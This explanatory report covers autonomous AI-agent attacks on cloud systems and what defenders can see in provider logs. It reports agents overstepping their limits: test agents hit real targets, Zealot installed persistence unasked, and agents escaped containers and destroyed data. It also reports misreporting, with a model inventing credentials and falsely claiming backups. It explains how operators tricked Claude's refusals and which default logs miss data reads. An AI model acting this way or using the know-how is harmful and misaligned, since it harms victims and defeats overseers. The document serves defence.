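# Autonomous AI cyberattacks on cloud infrastructure and how a defender would know

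## What does a defender see when someone attacks a cloud system?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. As organizations have moved to the cloud, intruders have begun attacking them there, and some now use AI to carry out most of the attack. In an autonomous attack, an AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop with software tools) chooses most of the actions, regardless of who set the goal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) counts it among the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The attack ran from July 9 to July 13 and used OpenAI's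 models, according to Fortune (2026).

Defenders of a cloud system usually see an attack through records, which they read afterwards or write software to read as they arrive. What they can see therefore depends largely on which records exist. The cloud provider creates some automatically, but the customer has to turn on others and usually pay for them.

### Renting computers through an interface

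A company that moves to the cloud rents computers and storage by sending requests to the provider's programming interface, a set of functions that other programs can call over the internet. A request might start a computer of a certain size, create a storage area, or give an employee permission to read it. Anyone with valid credentials can send these requests from anywhere, which is convenient for the company but also for a thief who steals them.

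Requests to a cloud system fall into two layers. Customers use the control plane to create, list and change resources, identities and permissions. Programs run and read stored data in the data plane. In AWS's storage example, creating or deleting a bucket (a named storage area) is a control-plane action, and reading or writing a file in it is a data-plane action.

Every request comes from a cloud identity, which is a user, a role or a service account (an identity for a program) that can hold permissions. Anyone who has an identity's credentials can act as that identity. Some credentials are long-lived keys that work until someone revokes them. Others are temporary. When a user takes on a role, the provider issues a session credential that soon expires. Temporary credentials are less dangerous if stolen, but they make the records harder to follow. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi,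 2026) points out that AWS's audit log attributes each action to the credential that performed it. An analyst who groups records by credential will therefore see one intruder as a different actor in each session. Grouping by network address can instead merge unrelated users who share an address.

Much cloud software runs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. A cluster is a group of machines that runs many containers, usually under a management system called Kubernetes. The cluster has its own control plane, with its own identities and audit log. An intruder who gets into one container may find credentials there for the cluster, and then others for the cloud account that contains it. Using access to one system to gain access to others is called lateral movement. At Hugging Face, the agent began on a machine that processed datasets, collected cloud and cluster credentials,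 and moved into several internal clusters.

### From a leaked key to copied data

Suppose a small company runs its web shop on AWS with the default logging settings. A developer accidentally publishes code containing an access key, and a stranger finds the key. The company's account has no record of this, because nothing has happened there yet.

An attacker who has a company's AWS access key tests it by asking AWS which identity it belongs to, then requests the names of the company's storage buckets, roles and stored secrets. AWS calls these control-plane requests management events. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log service, records them by default and keeps them for 90 days, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Each record shows which function was called, by which identity, when and from which address. The company also has thousands of similar records from its own staff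 and programs, and none of the attacker's requests looks wrong on its own.

Next the stranger takes on a role with wider permissions and receives a temporary session credential. AWS records this step too, and its records of the stranger's later actions show the new credential. The stranger uses it to read the database password from Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys. AWS records every call to that service, so the company could later show which identity asked for which secret and when.

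After this, the stranger leaves fewer records. They sign in to the shop's database with the stolen password, which involves no call to AWS's own interface, so CloudTrail does not record it. The role also gives access to the company's container cluster. AWS's managed Kubernetes service can produce five types of control-plane log, including the audit log, but AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs* states that each type is off until the customer enables it. Programs the stranger starts inside a container would appear only in process monitoring that the company had installed itself.

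Finally the stranger copies the customer files out of storage. By default, CloudTrail logs calls that concern buckets in Amazon S3, AWS's main storage service, but not requests for the objects inside them, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. Server access logging can also record these requests, but AWS's *Enabling Amazon S3 server access logging* states that it too is off by default. With these defaults, the company can prove that someone listed its buckets and read its password, but it can't tell whether they copied any files or how many.

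These defaults exist mostly because programs read files constantly, and writing and storing a log line for every read costs money. AWS's *Logging data events* notes that this logging carries extra charges and that customers must explicitly add each type of resource they want logged. They can limit logging to the buckets they care about, but then reads from any other bucket leave no record.

The other two large providers, Google Cloud and Azure, differ from AWS in what they log by default. Google Cloud writes Admin Activity logs, which cover changes, and customers cannot turn them off. Its Data Access logs are off by default except for BigQuery, a data-analysis service. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, these logs include calls that only read the configuration of resources. An intruder who only looks around a Google Cloud project can therefore go unrecorded, whereas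 AWS would have logged each request. According to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*, Azure collects an activity log automatically but collects resource logs only after the customer creates a setting for each resource. Microsoft describes the activity log as covering events such as configuration changes. Reading a password from Azure's Key Vault is recorded in the resource logs, according to *Azure Diagnostic Setting is not enabled for all services that support it*, by the security vendor Cloudaware.

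| What the intruder does | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists resources and roles | Record, 90 days | No record, with few exceptions | No record in the activity log, which covers changes |
| Grants an identity wider permissions | Record | Record | Record |
| Reads a stored secret | Record | No record | No record |
| Copies stored files | No record | No record | No record |

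*What each provider records under default settings.*

Even when a log entry exists, it may lack detail. Google Cloud's entries include the caller's identity and network address, but when one Google service calls another, the address appears only as "private", and for some refused read requests Google may redact the caller's email address. Other fields may be misleading because the caller writes them. Manivannan and Alharthi stress that this is true of file names and the "user agent", a label in which a program identifies itself, both of which the provider records unchanged. A label naming an ordinary tool therefore doesn't prove that the tool was used.

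### What changes when an AI agent is the intruder

An AI agent runs a simple loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the loop behind the company's coding agent, in which the model evaluates its instructions, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete. A tool can be anything the model can invoke, including a command line that sends requests to a cloud provider. Each result is added to the text from which the model chooses its next action. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* adds that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one instruction. The limit is the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, which the agent has to manage.

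The invented intrusion could have happened in three ways. A fixed script would have run steps its author wrote in advance, such as trying the key, listing the buckets and reading a secret with a certain name. If the company's secret had another name, the script would have stopped or moved on to the next step without it. In an AI-assisted attack, a person would have looked at the list of roles, perhaps asked a model to write a program to sort it, and then decided which role to try. In an autonomous attack, any person involved would have set the goal and left the rest to the agent, which would have read the refusal, picked another role and tried again.

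The Hugging Face case shows how this loop helps an attacker succeed where a script that failed as often would not. Fortune reports, based on the company's account, that most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed, but together they opened a way through.

The difference between the categories is one of degree. A person might step in for three decisions out of a thousand, and the attack would still count as autonomous because the agent chose most of the actions. A defender can't see the person or the agent's instructions, and in the audit log a request that a model chose has the same form as one that a person typed. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis of the Hugging Face attack by SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that tracks security threats, finds that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its moves were not. If that is right, the records that would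 expose a human thief would also expose an agent, but a defender could tell that it was an agent only from the pattern across many records.

### Seven steps from action to response

A record does nothing by itself. Visibility means the demonstrated ability to turn an attacker's action into a timely response, and seven things have to happen along the way:

1. The provider, or a tool the customer installed, records the action.
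2. The record reaches the place where the defender looks for it, sometimes minutes later and sometimes hours.
3. A rule matches the record and marks it as suspicious.
4. A person or a program correlates it with other signals, joining weak signs into one account of an attack.
5. The alert moves up to whoever has the duty to respond.
6. That person, or a system that stands in for them, reads it.
7. Someone acts, for example by revoking the stolen credentials.

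Every step on the list is required except correlation, which a strong enough signal doesn't need. In the web shop example, detection of the copied files would have failed at the first step. Detection of the stolen password would have passed that step but failed at the matching rule, because a recorded secret read alerts nobody until the customer builds the alert. To send a notification about such a read, AWS has customers connect CloudTrail to a separate log service and create an alarm there. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* also leaves it to customers to write the policies that turn a log entry into a notification.

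A defender can set up an alert and still miss the action it was meant to catch. In *Event pattern for retrieving secret values*, a question on AWS's user forum, a customer had written a rule to send a message whenever anyone retrieved a secret, but the rule did not appear to work. The accepted reply suggested that the rule lacked a setting that makes it cover all management events. The audit log would still have recorded the retrievals.

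Hugging Face got further along the chain. It used language models for triage (deciding which alerts deserve attention) and credits the correlation of signals with exposing the compromise. The intruder had moved through its clusters over a weekend, and the repairs it listed afterwards include a change to its alerting so that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change addresses the late steps, where an alert has to reach someone who is awake and responsible for acting on it.

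It matters where the chain breaks, because some failures are random and others happen every time. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the seven steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others. One action would then get through all seven about 70% of the time (0.95^7 ≈ 0.698). An intruder who takes thousands of actions gives the defender thousands of chances, so random failures soon stop mattering. But a log that is turned off fails every time, so it misses every copied file, however noisy the intruder is.

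### Three meanings of "knowing"

"Would we know?" is a common question after a publicised attack, and it can mean at least three things.

A defender can know that an intrusion is under way, and act on it, without knowing who or what is responsible. The evidence is the harm and the steps towards it, such as an identity reading a secret it never needed, or a role being used from an unfamiliar address.

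A defender can know that an AI agent is behind an intrusion without knowing which model the agent uses. Hugging Face said it was in this position on July 16, 2026, when it disclosed an attack on its systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes how OpenAI later learned that the agent was its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 20 it wrote again to ask for help revoking Hugging Face credentials that it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies had been looking at the same incident.

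The remaining meaning is knowing that one's own monitoring would have caught an attack. A month without alerts does not establish this, because a lack of alerts is evidence against an attack only to the extent that an attack would have triggered them. When file reads are not logged, the web shop's storage records look the same whether or not someone copied the customer files, so the lack of an alert should not change anyone's estimate of whether they were copied.

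Configuration screens are weak evidence too. Microsoft warns that enabling the "audit" category in the diagnostic settings for Azure SQL Database, its hosted database, does not turn on auditing, which has a separate setting. An administrator who enabled only that category could mistakenly report that auditing was on. Google Cloud advises customers to check their log collection in a test project before they create their real projects. That check covers the first two of the seven steps, and the rules and the people on call need separate tests.

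## How much of an intrusion do AI agents carry out on their own?

Defenders who want to test their monitoring against an attack need a threat model, which describes who might run an attacking agent, what that person wants, and how much of the work they would leave to the agent. Judging by the cases so far, it should cover states, criminals, and organizations that lose track of agents they were running for some other purpose.

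### Who might run an attacking agent

A state can use agents to spy on more organizations at once than its staff could handle. Anthropic reported an apparent example from September 2025, a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. A criminal can use an agent to do work they couldn't do themselves, as the person behind an extortion case called JADEPUFFER seems to have done in June 2026.

An organization can also become an attacker by accident. OpenAI did not realize that its own agent had broken into Hugging Face until the two companies compared notes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident on a smaller scale. In July 2026 it discovered that agents it was testing on a cybersecurity challenge had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. This happened 19 times, in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs. Some of these agents had the instructions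 they needed to solve the challenge as intended, according to the AISI statement quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

A company can often guess which criminals or governments would want to attack it, but it can't predict attacks by stray agents this way, because nobody chose the victim.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state and confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

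The operators built software that split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave each task to a separate instance of the model. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defenses. Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, but this story bypassed that training for long enough for the operators to launch the campaign.

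Each attack began when a person entered a target. The agent mapped the target's systems, searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit one, checked that the code worked, and reported back. It then waited for a person to approve the break-in. Once inside, it collected credentials and tried them on internal databases, container registries and logging systems to learn what each one opened. People approved using those credentials on especially sensitive systems and made the final decision about which data to take. The agent kept notes throughout, so the operators could resume an attack days later or pass it to someone else.

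Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the effort across the whole campaign. In one of its two examples, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the person spent two to ten minutes. In the other, the agent spent two to six hours going through a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, the person did about 1% to 14% of the work in these examples, a lower share than Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but it doesn't show how it turned these into a percentage.

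The percentage measures how much of the work the agent did, so it is a poor measure of who controlled the attacks. The human operators picked the targets, built the software, and could have stopped each attack before the break-in or before the theft. The attacks still count as autonomous because the agent chose most of the steps in between.

The model also made up results, such as credentials that did not work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The made-up credentials may also help defenders a little, since an agent that tries one leaves a record on any system that logs failed logins.

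Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account. The company names no victims and publishes no network addresses, file fingerprints or other technical details that other defenders could look for in their own logs. Anthropic could see only what the group asked of its model, so its knowledge of what happened inside the victims' networks comes mostly through the model's own work. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalog of attack techniques, has an entry on the campaign, but it relies on Anthropic's report for almost everything and so isn't independent confirmation. MITRE is also a little more cautious about the culprit, describing it as a "likely" China-linked actor.

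Anthropic does not directly answer this objection in its report. The company says it notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organizations where appropriate, so some people outside it may hold evidence that the public lacks. Admitting that its product broke into companies is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also advertises how capable the product is. The public can believe the outline of the campaign only as far as it trusts the company, and the exact percentages deserve less weight than the division of labor between the AI and its human operators.

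### JADEPUFFER

The extortion case is easier to check because the cloud security company Sysdig captured the code the attacker sent and published parts of it, along with network addresses that others can search for. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator.

The agent got in through Langflow, an open-source program for building applications that use language models. Older versions have a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the program run code on its machine without logging in. In May 2025, more than a year before the intrusion, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this one to its list of flaws that attackers were known to exploit.

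On the Langflow machine, the agent searched for database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys to AI services and cloud accounts. It copied Langflow's own database and scanned the internal network. It opened a file store that still had its default password and took a file containing another access key. Then it set up a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

The real target was a different server, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba program that stores settings for other software. The agent logged in to the database as administrator. Sysdig never saw the agent find the password and does not know where the password came from.

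The agent then tried to give itself an administrator account in Nacos, but the login failed. Thirty-one seconds later it sent a correction that deleted the broken account and created the password by another method, and 11 seconds after that the login worked. Clark's evidence that a model was in charge includes corrections like this one, which fitted the cause of the error and came faster than a person could have written them, and the comments the model wrote into its own code.

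The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It printed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The payment address in the note appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, but it is also a working wallet. Clark cannot tell whether the model recalled the address from its training data or the operator supplied it. The agent then deleted whole databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already backed them up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

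It is unclear how much of this happened in a real company's network. Clark writes that the agent saved one stolen file "inside the jail" and that it understood text "planted" for it to read. This wording suggests that the Langflow machine was a decoy that researchers had set up for attackers to find, though Clark doesn't say so. If it was, the agent's search through the file store shows what it would do in a company's network, but the database server was the only real victim, and the agent got into it with a password from somewhere else.

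The operator returned to the same Langflow machine after Sysdig's report. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a purpose-built encryption program that looked for about 180 file types, including trained AI models. This time the program encrypted its key so that whoever held the matching private key could recover the files. When a download of the program failed, the agent wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes, each fixing a fault in the last, until it could escape the container onto its host machine. The ransom note gave the same contact address as before.

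### What "end to end" means

In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said the model's own decisions directed the attack from start to finish. He also said a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen a victim. CyberScoop adds that the database password probably came from an earlier break-in.

These statements are compatible if "end to end" means from the goal to the result. OpenAI uses the phrase in roughly this way. In its *Path to Astra*, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability is to plan and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal", which someone else still supplies.

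Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, complains in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) that the phrase "fully agentic" can mislead people into thinking that nobody was involved. He points out that Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER, but many later reports applied the name to the model. He worries that people will blame AI and forget the person who can be held accountable, or will believe that agents already choose their own targets.

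In July 2026, the month of Sysdig's reports, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet detected any attacks by fully autonomous AI systems, according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*. The definition probably also explains this apparent contradiction, since JADEPUFFER does not qualify if "fully autonomous" requires that no person picked the victim.

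The reported cases do not fall on a single scale from less autonomy to more. In an extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025, people directed the operation more closely than in GTG-1002. But the model in the extortion case chose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, while the GTG-1002 operators chose the data themselves. Sysdig reported that in another case, from May 2026, an agent ran the part of an intrusion that follows the initial break-in. Alger (2026) reports in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* that it took less than an hour.

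The most useful question for a defender is probably whether the agent has to wait for human approval. GTG-1002's agents stopped for approval before breaking in and before taking data, so the attack could go no faster than the people who approved it. Sysdig saw no such stops in JADEPUFFER. An attack without them can run at full speed through a night or a weekend, and the defender can't count on a pause to catch up.

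### What agents do in tests

Real cases show what attackers did but not how often they failed, and outside researchers cannot repeat them. Laboratory tests help with both problems, but most have not included defenders.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a cloud intrusion using a system it built called Zealot. In Zealot, a supervising agent directs three specialist agents, one each for networks, web applications and cloud services. The researchers put Zealot on a machine in an isolated Google Cloud environment with deliberate weaknesses and told it in a few sentences to steal sensitive data from BigQuery.

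The agents scanned the network and found a second one connected to it. They exploited a flawed web application there to get a service account's credentials. The cloud agent used these to list the BigQuery datasets and picked one labeled "production", but Google Cloud refused it access. It then exported the table into a new storage bucket. When it couldn't read the bucket either, it gave itself the missing permission and took the data.

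Google Cloud's default logs would have recorded the new bucket, the changed permission and the access to BigQuery, but not the network scan or the final read of the exported file. Unit 42 describes no defenders, so the test can't show whether anyone would have read those log entries in time.

Zealot was not fully autonomous. Its network agent often got stuck studying an irrelevant address, and people sometimes had to intervene. Zealot also did things nobody had asked for, such as installing its own login key on a machine it had taken over so that it could return. Unit 42 describes how the attack unfolded but does not give a success rate or name the models.

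AISI's tests are better for measuring success. AISI runs each model several times on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and takes seven. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges, and finds that they got further with more computing power for each attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

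On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, *Zero Energy*. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker to find. Two models solved it, although AISI had built it over five months and had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

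| Test | What the agents attacked | Result | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zealot | Google Cloud environment with planted weaknesses | Took the data, with occasional human help | None described |
| *The Last Ones* | Small corporate network | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10 runs, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | None |
| *Cooling Tower* | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 runs | None |
| *Zero Energy* | Hardened corporate network | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none | Automatic protection software, but nobody to respond |

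The agents in *Zero Energy* had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI told them nothing about how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several features made the range easier than a real target. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. One Windows security feature was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the agents make connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they did not have to break in from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI calling this an unintended "position of assumed compromise", though the agents still had no login credentials.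 AISI plans to test inside and outside starting points separately in the next version.

The range also had no cloud identities, no real users and no old, forgotten systems. The strongest results therefore come from a network without any cloud services, and the cloud evidence comes from weaker tests. In one of these, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own cloud platform, with detection systems that mirrored the live version's. One model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to catch it.

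None of these tests measured whether an agent could get past people who were watching for it. *Zero Energy* had software that could record and block some actions, but nobody to read alerts or act on them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some real organizations' networks.

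Irregular, which tests the cyber abilities of AI models, did measure evasion separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of small tasks. From Sol to Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% at simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% at evasion. The small gain in evasion is encouraging for defenders, but small tasks are a limited guide to how well an agent would hide over a 15-hour intrusion, and the result covers only one pair of models.

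### Is any of this new?

Anthropic called GTG-1002 a fundamental shift in how advanced attackers use AI. Skeptics reply that human intruders had already done everything the attackers did, and the people who reported the cases mostly agree about the techniques. Clark writes that none of JADEPUFFER's techniques was novel or sophisticated, and Unit 42 concedes the same about Zealot. The GTG-1002 operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. John Bambenek, a security consultant, said in TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns* that the key detail in JADEPUFFER was that the flaw was already known.

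MITRE's catalog appears to support the skeptics too, but it is a weak test of whether the GTG-1002 campaign was new. Its entry sorts the campaign into 26 kinds of action, such as scanning for weaknesses, creating an account and using stolen credentials. One is obtaining access to an AI model, and almost all the rest would fit a human intruder equally well. But because the catalog classifies actions by kind, the entry would look the same whether an intruder performed them over three weeks or in an afternoon, against one company or thirty.

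Agents change the cost, parallel effort and skill involved in an attack. An attempt that costs a few hundred dollars is worth making against targets that would not justify weeks of a specialist's time. Clark expects attackers to try every old flaw on everyone, since extra attempts with an agent cost almost nothing. Attackers can reduce the cost further by stealing access to someone else's AI account and running the agent on it, a practice called LLMjacking.

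By Anthropic's figures, a person spends two to ten minutes for every one to four hours of the agent's work, so one person could in theory run roughly 6 to 120 such tasks at once. In practice they would manage fewer, because they also have to check for results the agent invented. Still, a small team could easily handle 30 targets at a time.

The evidence on skill is more mixed. Walton thinks JADEPUFFER's operator behaved like an amateur, because they let the agent encrypt a system without making sure it kept the key. ZeroFox, a security company that monitors criminal forums, had seen no ready-made kits for agent-run attacks on sale when it wrote about the case. It considered agent-written code unreliable and likely to result in broken ransom demands. The operator returned within weeks with a working key system, which suggests this obstacle may not last. Even the first attempt destroyed a production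 database, so an unskilled operator could already do serious damage without being able to profit.

For now, attackers who use the best models depend on companies that can monitor them and cut them off, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Companies can't do this with open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone can run them on their own machines. According to Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*, the NCSC estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months, and that open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra could therefore appear during 2027.

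The claim that agents only repeat known techniques has become harder to defend since *Zero Energy*. AISI reports that the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the services they faced, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this in its earlier ranges. However, Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets.

A detection rule that looks for a known technique would have had a fair chance against GTG-1002 or JADEPUFFER, but it would miss a technique that an agent had just invented. Detecting the harmful result instead doesn't depend on how the intruder got there. Either way, the defender has to act quickly. Chester Wisniewski, a security executive at Sophos, told TechTarget that attacks like JADEPUFFER are "noisy, but fast", because the agent keeps failing and trying again.

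## Why do these attacks strain ordinary monitoring?

The speed of these attacks is the easiest strain to measure, because investigators have published timelines that defenders can compare with the delays in their own alerts. One of the most detailed covers an attack on an AWS customer on November 28, 2025. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed it for Sysdig from the customer's audit log. They call the attack AI-assisted because they think the intruder used language models to explore the account, write code and make quick decisions. Part of their evidence is that some details, such as account numbers, look invented.

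### From a stolen key to administrator

The intruder found a working access key in a storage bucket that the customer had left public. The key belonged to a test user who could read settings across much of the account and change the code of the customer's Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on request.

At minute 6, after listing what the account contained, the intruder tried and failed to take on roles named "admin" and "Administrator", then succeeded with three others. At minute 8 they changed a function that ran with administrator rights and used it to get keys for an administrator's account. They needed three versions of the function because the first account they targeted had an administrator's name but not administrator rights. By minute 11 they had created an administrator user of their own.

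Sysdig's timeline lists nothing more until minute 58, when the intruder began running AI models at the customer's expense. From minute 65 to minute 95, they searched stored secrets, files and databases. At minute 102 they rented a machine with powerful graphics processors for $32.77 an hour, and shut it down five minutes later. The intruder lost access at minute 111, but Brucato and Clark do not say who cut it off or what alerted them.

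### A time budget for the defender

The time a defender needs starts when the intruder does something that a rule could match, and it has at least three parts.

The first problem is slow log delivery. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, the audit log arrives about five minutes after a request on average, with no guarantee. Tracebit, a security company, measured the delay and found this accurate. Some records take longer. A reply in AWS re:Post's *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures* says the interval is the same for everyone and customers can't shorten it.

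Next, a monitoring tool has to check the record against its rules. Many tools do this on a schedule. It is reasonable to assume a check every five minutes, so a record waits up to five minutes, which brings the total from action to alert to ten minutes. That may be optimistic, because a customer of Panther, a monitoring product, saw about 15 minutes.

The last part is triage. Elastic, which sells security software, reports that its security team used to spend 30 minutes investigating an alert by hand, and that queries and AI agents now do this in under three minutes.

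| Minutes | Manual triage | Automated triage | Instant triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log delivery | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait for the rule to run | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Triage | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **13** | **10** |

*Time from an intruder's action to a verdict on the alert, before anyone responds.*

Even if a rule had fired on the intruder's first request, manual triage would have finished 32 minutes after they became an administrator, automated triage five minutes after, and instant triage two minutes after. A record that happened to arrive just before the rule ran could save a few minutes. However, an alert on the first request is unlikely, because a single request to list something looks harmless. The failed attempts to become "admin" are a much clearer sign, but they came at minute 6, two minutes before the intruder became an administrator, and log delivery alone takes longer than that.

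AWS also sells its own detector, which flags requests that depart from an account's normal pattern. It would not have helped here either, because its findings typically arrive within 30 minutes of the activity, according to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*.

The same budget gives different results for other attacks. Several of the fastest cases involve ARTEX, an open-source framework in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Its developer published it on GitHub in July 2026 for authorized security testing, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). In one case Microsoft investigated, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked credentials to stealing data from Azure in five minutes. Google's investigators found that intruders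 in one ARTEX campaign usually took about four hours to get from the first account to deep access, but only 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to @IT's Japanese article *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*. For intrusions in general, Elastic's *Agentic SOCs* puts the average time from first compromise to lateral movement at 29 minutes in 2026.

| Attack | Time taken | Manual triage (40 min) | Automated triage (13 min) |
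|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, search for a leaked secret to stolen data | 5 min | Too late | Too late |
| Sysdig's AWS case, stolen key to administrator | 8 min | Too late | Too late |
| ARTEX, fastest case, first account to deep access | 15 min | Too late | 2 min to spare |
| Average intrusion, first compromise to lateral movement | 29 min | Too late | 16 min to spare |
| ARTEX, usual case, first account to deep access | About 4 hours | In time | In time |

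*The totals use AWS's log delivery time, and other providers' delays may differ.*

Faster triage helps most in the middle of this table. Elastic's three minutes end when the investigation is finished, so an analyst still has to decide what to do and respond in the time left.

### What only prevention can stop

A defender who misses the first eight minutes can still prevent some of the damage. Triage of an alert on the new administrator user, which appeared at minute 11, would have finished at minute 24 if automated and at minute 51 if manual. Both times are before the intruder first used AI models at minute 58, searched widely for secrets and rented a machine. Even manual triage would have been useful in this case because the intruder left a long gap before those steps. An agent that needs no one's approval might not leave one.

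The bill for stolen AI use, or LLMjacking, grows by the minute. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, has seen it cost victims more than $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). At that rate, a 40-minute delay costs about $2,800 and a 13-minute delay about $900. Faster triage reduces this bill in proportion, but it can't undo the harm once an intruder has read a secret.

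Gaining administrator access is closer to the second kind. By minute 11 the intruder held the original stolen key, keys for two administrator accounts, and several role sessions. Revoking only the stolen key would have left the other keys and the sessions working.

So the defender has to block the first eight minutes of the attack with controls set up in advance, and several ordinary ones would have worked. The customer could have kept the key out of a public bucket, or used temporary credentials that would probably have expired before anyone found them. It could have let the test user change only the functions it needed to, or given the function fewer permissions. Brucato and Clark also recommend keeping fixed versions of each function, so that an intruder has to change two things before altered code reaches the live system.

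A company with several AWS accounts can set a policy for all of them that allows only certain AI models or types of machine, and the limits hold even after an intruder becomes an administrator. These controls act when the request arrives, so defenders don't have to wait for a log. However, they also block employees with an unusual but legitimate need, and someone has to keep them up to date. The test user's broad permissions were probably deliberate, since it seems to have existed to run AI tasks through those functions.

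Prevention and detection also help each other. An intruder whose quickest route is blocked has to try others, and each attempt takes time and leaves records. That could stretch an eight-minute attack to 30 minutes, long enough for automated triage to catch it.

### Theft that looks like administration

AWS accepted every credential the intruder used. The audit log showed a test user listing resources and updating a function, which is roughly what the customer had created that user to do. An alert on every change to a function's code would also fire whenever a developer released an update.

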